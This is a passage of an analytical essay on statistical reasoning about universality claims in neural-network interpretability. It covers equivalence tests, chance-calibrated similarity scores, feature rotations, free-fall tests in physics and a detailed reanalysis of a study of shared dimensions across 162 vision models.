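When the aim is to rule out another explanation, the alternative hypothesis should be what that explanation predicts. If similar spelling could explain Mathewson's shared concepts only through a correlation of about 0.5, the data are roughly 7,000 times more likely under zero correlation than under that explanation. Spelling could still have a weak influence, but Mathewson's argument allows for one.

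## Why independence from model attributes is not universality

The final step of the argument is to infer universality from independence. Even if a researcher showed that similarity between models is independent of their size, the models might still have almost nothing in common.

### Two sets of ten models

The table shows two invented sets of ten models. Each score measures how closely a model matches a fixed reference model, on a scale from 0 to 1.

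| Parameters (billions) | Score in set 1 | Score in set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 0.05 | 0.92 |
| 16 | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| 32 | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| 64 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 128 | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| 256 | 0.06 | 0.96 |
| 512 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| **Correlation with size in doublings** | **0.00** | **0.99** |

A null correlation is neither sufficient nor necessary for universality. In set 1, similarity to the reference is uncorrelated with model size, but none of the models resembles the reference. Every model in set 2 matches the reference closely, even though similarity correlates almost perfectly with size.

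This follows from the formula for r, which subtracts the average score, so adding the same number to every score leaves r unchanged. If we subtracted 0.88 from each score in set 2, the scores would run from 0.02 to 0.09 and the correlation would still be 0.99. More data would not help. A thousand models with scores around 0.05 could easily pass an equivalence test for a negligible correlation with size, and they would be no more alike than the ten in set 1. If networks had nothing in common, their similarity could be at chance level whatever their size, accuracy or architecture, and it would then be independent of every attribute.

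Set 2 also raises a problem for the first premise, that a universal property should not depend on model attributes. If the property is "scores at least 0.90", all ten models have it, so its presence doesn't depend on size, although the degree of similarity does. The trend still matters for models outside the tested range, since a straight line fitted to set 2 predicts a score of only about 0.82 for a model with a million parameters.

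### Attributes, training runs and models outside the sample

Universality concerns every way in which models can differ, but a study can measure only a few. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) developed a test of whether two models solve a task with the same algorithm. They make variants of each model by altering parts that play no role in the task, then check whether each model's representations are closer to those of its own variants than to those of the other model. The score is near 1 if this comparison can't distinguish the two models and near 0 if it always can.

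Sun and Toneva applied the test to a task in which John and Mary go to a store, John gives someone a drink, and the model has to name Mary as the recipient. The average score was 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two. Earlier studies of circuits had also found that Pythia models of all sizes used one circuit and GPT-2 models another. A researcher who tested only Pythia models, from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, might have found that size made no difference and called the mechanism universal.

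Differences between training runs are even easier to miss. Suppose that a feature develops in 60% of training runs, whatever the model's size. Its presence is independent of size, but two randomly chosen runs will both have it only 36% of the time. A researcher with one training run of each model would find the feature in some models and not in others, with no correlation with any attribute. Random seeds have no natural order, so similarity can't be correlated with them either. Gurnee and colleagues could detect this variation because they compared several training runs of the same model.

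Evidence of universality also depends on which population the models represent. Suppose a researcher draws ten models independently and at random, and all ten have a certain feature. If a share q of the population lacks the feature, the probability of this result is (1 − q)¹⁰, which stays above 5% until q reaches about 26%. The data are therefore compatible with a quarter of the population lacking the feature. Bringing this limit below 5% would take 59 models with no exceptions. In practice, researchers use models that companies and universities have chosen to release, many of them related, so even this limit applies only to models of that kind.

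### The level of similarity and its chance baseline

Direct evidence for universality has to show that similarity is high for every pair of models. A high average is not enough, because it can occur even when one model differs from all the others. If nine models match one another at 0.9 and a tenth matches each of them at only 0.1, the average over all 45 pairs is still 0.74. With 29 matching models and one exception, it rises to 0.85. A researcher should therefore report the spread of the scores and a lower confidence limit for the worst pair. A claim that all pairs score above 0.8 requires the lower limit for every pair to exceed 0.8. This needs no correction for multiple testing because every pair has to pass, as when several equivalence tests are all required to pass.

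What counts as high depends on the score that unrelated models would get. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that this chance level rises with a network's width, the number of values in each internal representation. CKA, a standard similarity score, compares how similar each pair of inputs is in one model with how similar the same pair is in the other. For two unrelated sets of random numbers with width d and n inputs, it averages about

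d / (n + d)

With 1,024 inputs, the chance level of CKA between random representations is 0.11 at a width of 128, 0.50 at 1,024 and 0.89 at 8,192. In a very wide network, random representations of different inputs are nearly at right angles, so each input resembles only itself in both models, and this shared pattern raises CKA. Activity in real networks is concentrated in fewer directions, so chance levels are usually lower, but they still rise with width.

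Depth inflates scores in a different way. Researchers often don't know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 12 layers give 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers give 2,304. If the models were unrelated and the comparisons independent, the highest score would lie about 2.6 standard deviations above the chance average in the first case and 3.5 in the second. (Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real difference is smaller.)

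Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by calculating what the same two models would score by chance. They keep one model's representations in order and shuffle the other's, which might pair a photo of a dog with a caption about a bridge. They recalculate the score and repeat this many times, typically 200. This gives a threshold τ that chance scores exceed only about 5% of the time. If the original score s is above τ, the calibrated score is

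(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

and otherwise it is zero. A raw score of 0.60 becomes 0.56 if the threshold is 0.10, but only 0.20 if it is 0.50. When researchers report the highest score over all layers, the calibration applies each shuffle to every layer and takes the highest shuffled score, so the threshold reflects the same search.

Gröger and colleagues used this method to re-examine a claim that networks converge on a shared representation of reality as they become more capable. They compared 204 pairs of a language model and a vision model, using 1,024 captioned images as inputs. They then correlated each similarity score with the language model's capability.

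| Similarity score | What it compares | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Overall layout | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | Overall layout | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Each input's ten nearest neighbours | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

The chance level of the neighbour score is 10/1,023, or about 1%, regardless of width. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are close to which, but not on overall layout or exact distances. In one passage they say that the trend in overall similarity "disappears", which is too strong for a correlation of 0.45.

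In the debate over convergence, a correlation between similarity and capability counts as evidence for shared representations, while in arguments from invariance, the absence of that correlation does. The two claims differ, since convergence concerns how networks change as they improve. But anyone who would accept either result as evidence of shared representations is not using the correlation as a test. The kind of similarity that held up best after calibration was also the kind that depended most on capability.

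Two untrained networks could beat the shuffled baseline used for calibration, because both receive the same inputs and similar inputs tend to produce similar activity even before training. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several interpretability methods produce plausible explanations for networks with random parameters. (The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard analyses found apparent responses to social emotions in a dead fish.) Researchers who claim that networks learn the same features should therefore also compare their scores with those of untrained networks.

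### Testing a criterion on false matches

Researchers can also test a similarity criterion on matches they know to be false. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) did this with linear maps between the internal representations of Pythia language models. Its descriptive criterion accepted a map if the map explained more than half the variance in new data, or if the CKA score between the two sets of representations was above 0.5. The criterion accepted 12 of 20 deliberately false maps in the Pythia models and 12 of 15 in protein models.

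Part of this failure was inevitable, because CKA doesn't involve the map. Adding a random rotation to a genuine map made its predictions much worse than guessing the average but left the CKA score unchanged. CKA can support the claim that two models have similar representations overall, but it can't show that a particular feature in one model corresponds to a particular feature in the other.

The study also used a functional test. It changed the first model's internal state at one position, used the map to translate this change for the second model, and compared the effects on the two models' outputs. In the language models, this test rejected all 20 false maps and accepted all four genuine ones. Four is a small sample, though, and a test that missed half of all genuine maps would still accept all four about 6% of the time.

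The paper's most extreme example comes from physics, where researchers who want to describe a complicated system with fewer variables often require the new variables to predict their own future. A description that sets every state to zero does this perfectly. It passed on 124 of 129 chaotic systems, although it contains no information about any of them. The criterion "similarity does not correlate with size" has the same weakness, since ten models with nothing in common can meet it.

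A criterion can also reject every false case and still accept too much. Sparse autoencoders split a network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The study labelled each feature with the next word or word piece that its activity best singled out. This procedure rejected all 16 false features. But removing the accepted features one at a time showed that only 45% of those that could be evaluated mattered specifically for predicting their word, compared with 0.5% of similar control features. Two models might therefore both appear to have a feature for the same word when only one uses it to predict that word.

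### What "the same feature" means after a rotation

Two models may also have matching features that line up only after a rotation. Suppose two networks each represent a text by two numbers, and French texts lie to the right in one and at the top in the other. A quarter turn makes the two layouts coincide. Rotation doesn't change distances, so a score that compares distances would be perfect even before the turn. But a tool that looks for French texts on the right would fail in the second network.

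McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, looked for this effect in nine separately trained copies of a Pythia model with 70 million parameters. In most layers, a sparse autoencoder trained on one copy reconstructed the other copies' activity worse than guessing the average would. When McCann rotated the other copies' activity to match that copy's as closely as possible, the same autoencoder explained 85% to 99% of the variance. The rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones.

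McCann concludes that features are universal up to rotation, but the reconstruction figures are weaker evidence for individual features than they appear. In a smaller model, the autoencoder explained about 98% to 99% of the variance in rotated activity from other copies, but it also explained 94% to 98% of the variance in random noise with the same means and covariances as real activity. Good reconstruction may therefore show only that the rotation lined up the directions in which activity varies most.

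A stricter measure is whether a feature is active on the same words in two copies. In the Pythia models, rotation raised the average correlation from between 0.01 and 0.08, depending on the layer, to between 0.25 and 0.44, which is still far from a complete match.

Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with random rotations. Before any rotation, autoencoders trained separately on each copy had features with nearly the same directions, with an average cosine above 0.9 in the middle layers (1 means parallel and 0 means perpendicular). After a random rotation in 512 dimensions, even the best match among 4,096 features should typically have a cosine below 0.2. McCann's explanation is that these directions describe only the autoencoder's output, while the rotation disrupts how it encodes its input. But the output uses the same coordinates as the input, so a rotation should affect both.

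In a post about the work, *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann notes that the account has not been tested on models with more than 10 billion parameters. It would be refuted if rotation brought no improvement for a pair of such models.

Researchers who claim universality therefore have to specify which transformations they allow before calling two features the same. Allowing more transformations makes both true and false matches easier to find. A rotation in 512 dimensions has 130,816 adjustable angles, and a general linear map has 262,144 adjustable numbers. A general linear map fitted to pure noise with 1,024 inputs would appear to explain about half the variance, so researchers have to test it on inputs they did not use for fitting. Sun and Toneva's definition is in principle even looser, since two models count as equivalent if they implement the same algorithm.

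The answer can depend entirely on whether rotation is allowed. Without rotation, the feature correlations between McCann's copies were about as low as the scores in set 1, but with rotation they were moderate. A correlation with model size can't show which definition is appropriate, and could itself differ between the two.

### The universality of free fall

Physics has a universality claim that does rest on null results. According to general relativity, all objects fall with the same acceleration in a gravitational field, whatever their composition, as long as no other force acts on them. Physicists test this by measuring the Eötvös parameter, the difference between two objects' accelerations as a share of their average:

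η = 2(a_A − a_B) / (a_A + a_B)

The satellite MICROSCOPE (2016–2018) carried two concentric cylinders, one of a platinum alloy and the other of a titanium alloy. Electrostatic forces kept them in position, and a difference in the forces required would have shown that the cylinders fell differently. Touboul, Métris and colleagues (2022), in *MICROSCOPE mission*, report η = −1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵, with a statistical error of 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ and a systematic error of up to 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵. Together, the errors give an exclusion bound of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵. If two objects fell a thousand kilometres at constant accelerations that differed by no more than this fraction, they would end up at most six billionths of a metre apart.

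This null result supports universality because η directly measures how differently two objects fall. If platinum and titanium fell very differently, η would be large. A correlation between similarity and model size does not measure how much the models differ.

The researchers also checked that they would have noticed a violation by adding artificial ones to the data, which they recovered correctly. A second pair of cylinders, both platinum, gave η = 0 within measurement error. *Result of the MICROSCOPE Weak Equivalence Principle test* (2022) cites this control as confirmation that the limit is reliable.

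Titanium and platinum are only two materials, so physicists also rely on theory and on tests with other objects. *In-orbit Test of the Weak Equivalence Principle with Atom Interferometry* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared clouds of two rubidium isotopes aboard the China Space Station. The result, η = (−3.1 ± 4.6) × 10⁻⁷, is far less precise than MICROSCOPE's, but it extends the evidence from solid objects to atoms in orbit.

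An older test of free fall shows how a null result can hide a correlation. A 1922 paper by Eötvös, Pekár and Fekete compared 11 pairs of materials and found no violation of the equivalence principle. *The Eötvös Paradox* (Fischbach and Krause, 2019) calculates an average difference of (−1.9 ± 2.4) × 10⁻⁹, which is consistent with zero, although seven of the 11 individual differences were not.

In 1986, Fischbach and colleagues compared these differences with the number of protons and neutrons in a material relative to its mass. Eötvös could not have considered this attribute, because physicists discovered the neutron only in 1932. The published figures give a correlation of about 0.92. Fischbach's team suggested that an unknown fifth force with a range of about 200 metres was responsible.

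Later experiments did not confirm the fifth force. Fischbach (2015), in *The fifth force*, accepts that a force with the properties originally assumed doesn't exist. Nobody has fully explained the pattern in the old data, although one proposal is that the apparatus was sensitive to small variations in gravity around it.

The average of zero did not rule out a relation between the differences and composition, but the correlation of 0.92 was not enough to show that free fall depends on composition. More precise experiments settled the question, at least for the force originally proposed. They had to be done on the ground, because a force with a range of 200 metres would not reach a satellite. Even MICROSCOPE's bound therefore applies only to forces that act over long enough distances.

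### Ruling out a rival explanation

A null correlation can still help rule out a rival explanation if the researcher has direct evidence of similarity and bounds the rival's effect. MICROSCOPE's researchers did this for temperature, because temperature changes could have imitated a difference in free fall. They deliberately heated parts of the satellite and tilted it for 32 days to let in more light reflected from Earth, then used the results to calculate how large the effect of temperature could be. The effect could be above zero as long as it was too small to change the conclusion.

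Interpretability researchers can do something similar. Suppose that the average calibrated similarity between pairs of models is 0.70, and a critic suggests that the models are similar only because they trained on overlapping text. The overlap ranges from 0 to 0.5, with an average of 0.2. A regression of similarity on overlap gives a slope whose 90% interval has an upper limit of 0.3. If the relation is a straight line, overlap can account for at most about 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 of the average similarity. The critic would then need a different explanation for the remaining 0.64, and this result doesn't rule out any others.

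This works only if overlap varies enough and the sample includes pairs with little or no overlap. If every pair had an overlap close to 0.2, overlap could produce all of the similarity without any visible correlation. The same problem affects Mathewson's null correlation for spelling. Its exclusion bound of 0.27 means spelling accounts for at most about 7% of the variation in convergence across concepts, on a straight-line fit. The bound doesn't measure how much spelling contributes to the average level of convergence. Mathewson addresses that separately by comparing languages that share no letters.

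## A full case: what 162 vision models share

Mahner and colleagues' study of vision models includes direct evidence that networks share features, a set of non-significant results about model attributes, and a conclusion based partly on the non-significant results. It also includes enough numbers for others to check most of the steps. The figures below come from the November 2026 version, which revised a first version from May.

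### How the study measures universality

Mahner and colleagues showed each of 162 models the same 22,248 photographs, twelve for each of 1,854 kinds of object. They recorded the activity in each model's penultimate layer and calculated how similar every pair of photographs was in that model. This gives a table S with 22,248 rows and columns, which they approximated as

S ≈ WWᵀ

where W has one row per photograph and 50 columns, and none of its entries is negative. Each column is a dimension, which gives every photograph a weight. Two photographs count as similar if they have high weights on the same dimensions. Because weights can't cancel each other out, many dimensions are easy to read. One has its highest weights on prepared food, another on plants. With 50 dimensions per model, the study has 8,100 in total.

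To compare two models, the researchers paired their dimensions one to one, choosing the pairing with the best overall match. The match between two partners is the squared cosine of the angle between their lists of weights, which is 1 if the lists are proportional. To correct for chance matches, they shuffled the photographs 1,000 times and calibrated the scores as Gröger and colleagues did, so any match below the chance threshold counts as zero.

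A dimension's universality score is its average match across the other 161 models, and a model's score is the average over its 50 dimensions. The scores are robust to changes in the method. Model rankings from a random fifth of the sample had a median correlation of 0.97 with the full rankings, and those from a different set of photographs had a correlation of 0.81.

### The direct evidence

Mahner and colleagues also applied the method to random noise, the raw pixels of the photographs, and untrained versions of the 79 distinct architectures in the sample.

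| Source of the dimensions | Compared with | Average universality |
|---|---|---|
| Trained models | Other trained models | 0.196 |
| Random noise | Trained models | 0.030 |
| Raw pixels | Trained models | 0.031 |
| Untrained models | Trained models | 0.047 |
| Untrained models | Other untrained models | 0.223 |

Trained models share far more with one another than with noise or pixels. The score for noise is slightly above zero because about 5% of chance matches exceed the threshold.

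In the last row, untrained networks share at least as much with one another as trained networks do, so the amount of sharing can't show that networks learn the same features. The better evidence is that the dimensions untrained networks share hardly match those of trained networks.

The content of the shared dimensions supports this too. The researchers asked 432 people to look at the top photographs for 1,059 representative dimensions. Among the least universal dimensions, 78% had no recognisable theme, compared with 4% of the most universal. Of the most universal dimensions, 80% represented a kind of object or concept, sometimes combined with a visual property such as colour. Models with higher universality scores also better predicted activity in a region of the macaque brain that responds to objects (r = 0.74). Among untrained networks, the correlation was 0.06.

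"Universal" is a relative term here. When the researchers factorised the same model again from different random starting points, the median match was 0.84, so the average score of 0.196 is less than a quarter of the match the method could find. The food dimension's average of 0.30 could mean that it has a close counterpart in about a third of the models and none in the rest, or a weak counterpart in all of them.

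### The null results and how the paper words them

Mahner and colleagues then tested whether a model's universality score depends on its size, accuracy, architecture, training data or objective (the task it was trained to do). The correlations with size and accuracy were not significant, and neither were most of the comparisons between groups of models.

The paper uses these results in both of the ways described at the start. In the ruling-out use, it treats the correlations as "ruling out model performance or size as trivial explanations". In the invariance use, it argues that universality seems to be "a general property of learned visual representations" because it appears across so many designs.

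The paper's wording is also firmer in the abstract than in the results section. The results section accurately describes the difference between two kinds of objective as "not significant after correction", but the abstract states that differences in architecture, objective, training data, size and performance "do not explain the emergence of universal dimensions". Farrar and colleagues found the same tendency in animal cognition research.

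### Size and accuracy

The table applies the equivalence test from earlier to the published correlations, with Δ = 0.2 again chosen only for illustration.

| Attribute | Models | Correlation | Ordinary p | 90% interval | Equivalence p at Δ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 162 | 0.08 | 0.31 | −0.05 to 0.21 | 0.061 |
| Accuracy (ranks) | 101 | −0.04 | 0.72 | −0.20 to 0.13 | 0.054 |
| Accuracy (ordinary) | 101 | 0.19 | 0.052 | 0.03 to 0.34 | 0.46 |

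None of the three passes, although the first two come close. With the same correlation, about 184 independent models would have been enough for size to pass. A correlation of 0.21, the upper end of the interval for size, would account for about 4% of the variation in universality, so the data support the claim that any straight-line relation with size is fairly weak. But many of the 162 models are related. If they carried only as much information as 100 independent ones, the interval would extend to 0.24.

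The sample also mixes size with other attributes. It includes 25 models with the same architecture and training images, each trained for a different task. They are nearly the same size, and their universality scores are low for reasons unrelated to size. Such a group can hide or exaggerate a trend among the other models, so a correlation that adjusts for objective and training data would be more informative.

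The two results for accuracy suggest different conclusions. The main text gives only the rank correlation, which is close to zero. An appendix gives the ordinary correlation, which is 0.19 with a 90% interval that excludes zero. If networks converge as they become more capable, the correlation should be positive, and a one-sided test of that prediction would have given p = 0.026. A researcher looking for convergence could have reported this result as evidence for it.

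Mahner and colleagues attribute the higher value to a small number of outliers. This may be right, but they don't report the correlation without those models. If most models in the sample have similar accuracy, the few with unusual accuracy also provide most of the information about a relation. In a Bayesian analysis with a flat prior, the data favour a zero correlation by about 6 to 1 for size, but by only 1.3 to 1 for the ordinary correlation with accuracy.

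### When a correction for multiple tests favours the desired result

For the other attributes, the researchers compared groups of models that differed in one respect and were otherwise as similar as possible. They made five comparisons and applied a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. Without it, five tests of true null hypotheses would produce at least one false positive about 23% of the time.

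In the table below, ω² estimates the share of the variation in universality that lies between the groups, and Hedges' g is the difference between two groups, measured in standard deviations. The last column shows the values without the correction.

| Comparison | Models | Effect | Corrected p | Uncorrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four classes of architecture | 64 | ω² = 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.065 |
| Four groups of visual tasks | 23 | ω² = 0.60 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
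| Contrastive or other self-supervised objective | 10 | g = 1.76 | 0.065 | 0.013 |
| Training on images, captions or both | 9 | ω² = 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.086 |
| Smaller or larger version of ImageNet | 12 | g = −0.18 | > 0.99 | 0.75 |

The published test statistics confirm that the factor was five. The comparison of images and captions has F = 3.80 with 2 and 6 degrees of freedom. When the first of these is 2 and the second is m, the p-value is exactly

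p = (1 + 2F/m)^(−m/2)

which gives 0.086 here. Five times that is 0.43, the published value. The architecture comparison gives the same answer, since its F of 2.54 corresponds to p = 0.065 before correction.

In the third row, whether the result is significant depends on the number of tests in the set. The row compares contrastive training, which teaches a network to represent altered copies of an image similarly and different images differently, with alternatives such as predicting how far an image has been rotated. Models with contrastive objectives scored 1.76 standard deviations higher, more than twice the difference that psychologists conventionally call large. The uncorrected p-value was 0.013. Correcting for the five tests in the set raised it to 0.065, which is not significant. With four tests it would have been 0.052, and with three it would have been 0.039, which is significant.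 A researcher could make almost any difference non-significant by adding comparisons to the set.

A Bonferroni correction reduces false alarms but makes a test more likely to miss real effects. This is appropriate when a researcher wants to claim that an attribute matters, because the claim then needs stronger evidence. But if the researcher treats non-rejection as evidence that an attribute doesn't matter, the correction makes that conclusion easier to reach even when it is wrong.

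Dividing the significance threshold by five can make real effects much harder to detect in small samples. Suppose that training on the larger version of ImageNet changed universality by 0.8 standard deviations. A comparison of six models with six others would detect this about 24% of the time at the usual threshold and about 8% of the time at the stricter one.

Whether the contrastive result is significant depends on the correction used. Holm's method, which limits the chance of any false alarm as strictly as Bonferroni's, multiplies the second-smallest of five p-values by four and gives 0.052. The Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results, gives 0.033, so the contrastive result would be significant. A claim about whether the objective affects universality shouldn't depend on the choice of correction.

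Researchers who want to support "no effect" should run equivalence tests instead, and correct those only if they plan to report whichever ones pass.

### What the group comparisons can rule out

Mahner and colleagues helpfully report effect sizes, which show how uncertain most of the nulls are. For architecture, they also give a 95% interval for ω², from −0.02 to 0.29. The estimate can fall below zero because it subtracts the differences expected by chance. Architecture might make no difference, or it might account for 29% of the variation among these models. Two of the four classes contain only six and three models.

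The paper says that "data scale had no effect on universality", based on six models trained on the smaller version of ImageNet and six trained on the larger. It doesn't give an interval for this comparison, but the published values are enough to calculate one. With six models per group, g has a standard error of about 0.53, so the 90% interval is

−0.18 ± 1.645 × 0.53

or about −1.05 to 0.70. Training on the larger set could lower universality by a full standard deviation or raise it by 0.7. The observed difference is small, but the study is too small to show that the true difference is.

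A better analysis might narrow the interval without new models. The researchers matched the two groups by architecture family but compared them as if they were unrelated. Comparing each model with its counterpart would remove the differences between architectures from the error. The comparison of images and captions similarly treats differences due to size as noise, although its nine models come in three sizes for each objective.

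### Evidence that training affects universality

The null results for the training objective are inconclusive, and other evidence favours an effect. In the comparison of visual tasks, where all the models had the same architecture and training images, the task accounted for about 60% of the variation in universality. Models trained to recognise objects or scenes scored highest, and those trained on two-dimensional tasks such as removing noise scored lowest.

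Mahner and colleagues report this effect clearly but conclude that the objective may only "slightly modulate universality in specific model subsets". The group averages ranged from 0.05 to 0.12. The lowest is barely above the 0.047 that untrained networks scored against trained ones, so training on two-dimensional tasks produced hardly any of the dimensions that other trained models share.

The two non-significant comparisons of objectives also provide some evidence of an effect when combined. They use different models, so their uncorrected p-values are roughly independent. Their product k is 0.013 × 0.086, or about 0.0011. If neither objective mattered, the probability of a product this small would be

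k(1 − ln k) ≈ 0.009

This calculation is approximate because the researchers scored all the models against the same reference set. Still, two results that are each non-significant would together be fairly unlikely if there were no effect.

*Objective Drives the Consistency of Representational Similarity Across Datasets* also found that the training objective was a crucial factor, but in a different outcome: whether vision models that look similar on one set of images also look similar on another. Similarities between self-supervised models, which learn without labels or captions, were fairly consistent across many image sets. Similarities between models trained with captions or object categories varied more.

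The evidence on training data is weaker but points in the same direction. In an appendix, Mahner and colleagues compare four models that differ only in their training images.

| Training images | Universality |
|---|---|
| Faces | 0.056 |
| Scenes | 0.086 |
| Varied photographs (OpenImages) | 0.102 |
| Varied photographs (ImageNet) | 0.106 |

The model trained on faces scored about half as high as the two trained on varied photographs, although its training set was more than twice the size of ImageNet. The main text nevertheless concludes that the choice of training data didn't "substantially" change universality. With only one model for each training set, nobody can tell how much of the difference is noise between training runs. The appendix more cautiously describes an association between broader training images and higher universality, and warns that the comparison can't establish the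 cause.

The clearest evidence comes from comparing nine models before and after further training to match human judgements of similarity. Universality rose in eight of the nine, from 0.203 to 0.258 on average (95% interval for the increase, 0.011 to 0.100). Mahner and colleagues present this as support for a link between universality and human perception. It also means that changing what a model is trained to do can change its universality by about a quarter.

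### A test that supports sameness by rejecting

One test in the study rightly puts the burden of proof on the claim of similarity. Seven of the models share an architecture and the objective of matching images with captions, but companies and research groups trained them on different collections of web images. Mahner and colleagues measured how much universality varied among the seven, then drew 10,000 random sets of seven from all 162 models. Only 0.9% of the random sets varied as little as the original seven.

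The null hypothesis here is that the seven models vary as much as any others, so rejecting it supports the claim that they are alike. As in an equivalence test, noise makes that claim harder to support. If the universality scores had been very unreliable, the seven would have varied about as much as a random set, and the test would not have rejected the null hypothesis.

However, the test supports a narrower claim than "training data has no effect". Models in random sets differ in architecture, objective, size and data, so varying less than they do is an easy standard to meet. Suppose that random sets typically had a standard deviation of 0.08 and the seven models had one of 0.03. The test could find that the seven vary significantly less than random sets, yet two of them with scores one standard deviation above and below the average would differ by 0.06, slightly more than the average gain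 from further training on human judgements.

The estimate of variation is also imprecise because it comes from only seven models. If their scores roughly follow a bell curve, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the true standard deviation is 1.9 times the observed one. A stricter test would set a threshold for negligible variation in advance and require this upper limit to fall below it.

The result also counts against reading the other nulls as evidence that no attribute affects universality. If none did, seven models with the same architecture and objective would vary as much as any other seven. They vary less, so at least one of the things they have in common probably matters. It might be the architecture, the objective, the size, or training on large collections of captioned images, but this test can't distinguish among them.

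### Which conclusions the data support

The direct findings don't depend on any of the null results. Trained vision models share some dimensions well beyond chance, and the more widely shared dimensions tend to represent kinds of objects. These findings hold for the models in the sample and for photographs of everyday objects. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is biased towards systems people find useful.

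One null correlation in the paper is also precise enough to support a claim. The researchers measured how much worse they could reconstruct a model's similarity table after removing each dimension. Across all 8,100 dimensions, this loss had a rank correlation of 0.01 with universality. Even if each model's 50 dimensions counted as a single observation, the 90% interval would run only from about −0.12 to 0.14, which is within the equivalence margin of Δ = 0.2. Within individual models, the median correlation was 0.08. Shared dimensions are therefore not much more important to a model's representations than those specific to it. This limits the case for universality, because a good deal of each model's structure is its own.

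The claims about size, accuracy, architecture and the scale of the training data should each come with a bound, such as the limits of the intervals above.

The paper's statement that "no single inductive bias accounts for universality" is easier to defend than its abstract, because several attributes could each have an effect without any one explaining everything. But the data don't support the claim that the training objective is irrelevant. A fair conclusion would be that vision models of many designs partly converge on dimensions that represent kinds of objects, that how much they converge depends on their training objective, and that any linear relation between convergence and model size is weak.

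Mahner and colleagues have published the dimensions for all 162 models, so other researchers could narrow these ranges without training any models. They could estimate how much universality changes with each doubling of size, adjust for objective and training data, and compare each ImageNet model with its counterpart. Mahner and colleagues treat an increase of 0.055 after further training as meaningful, so a difference of that size between large and small models could hardly count as negligible. This suggests that the bound should be below 0.055.
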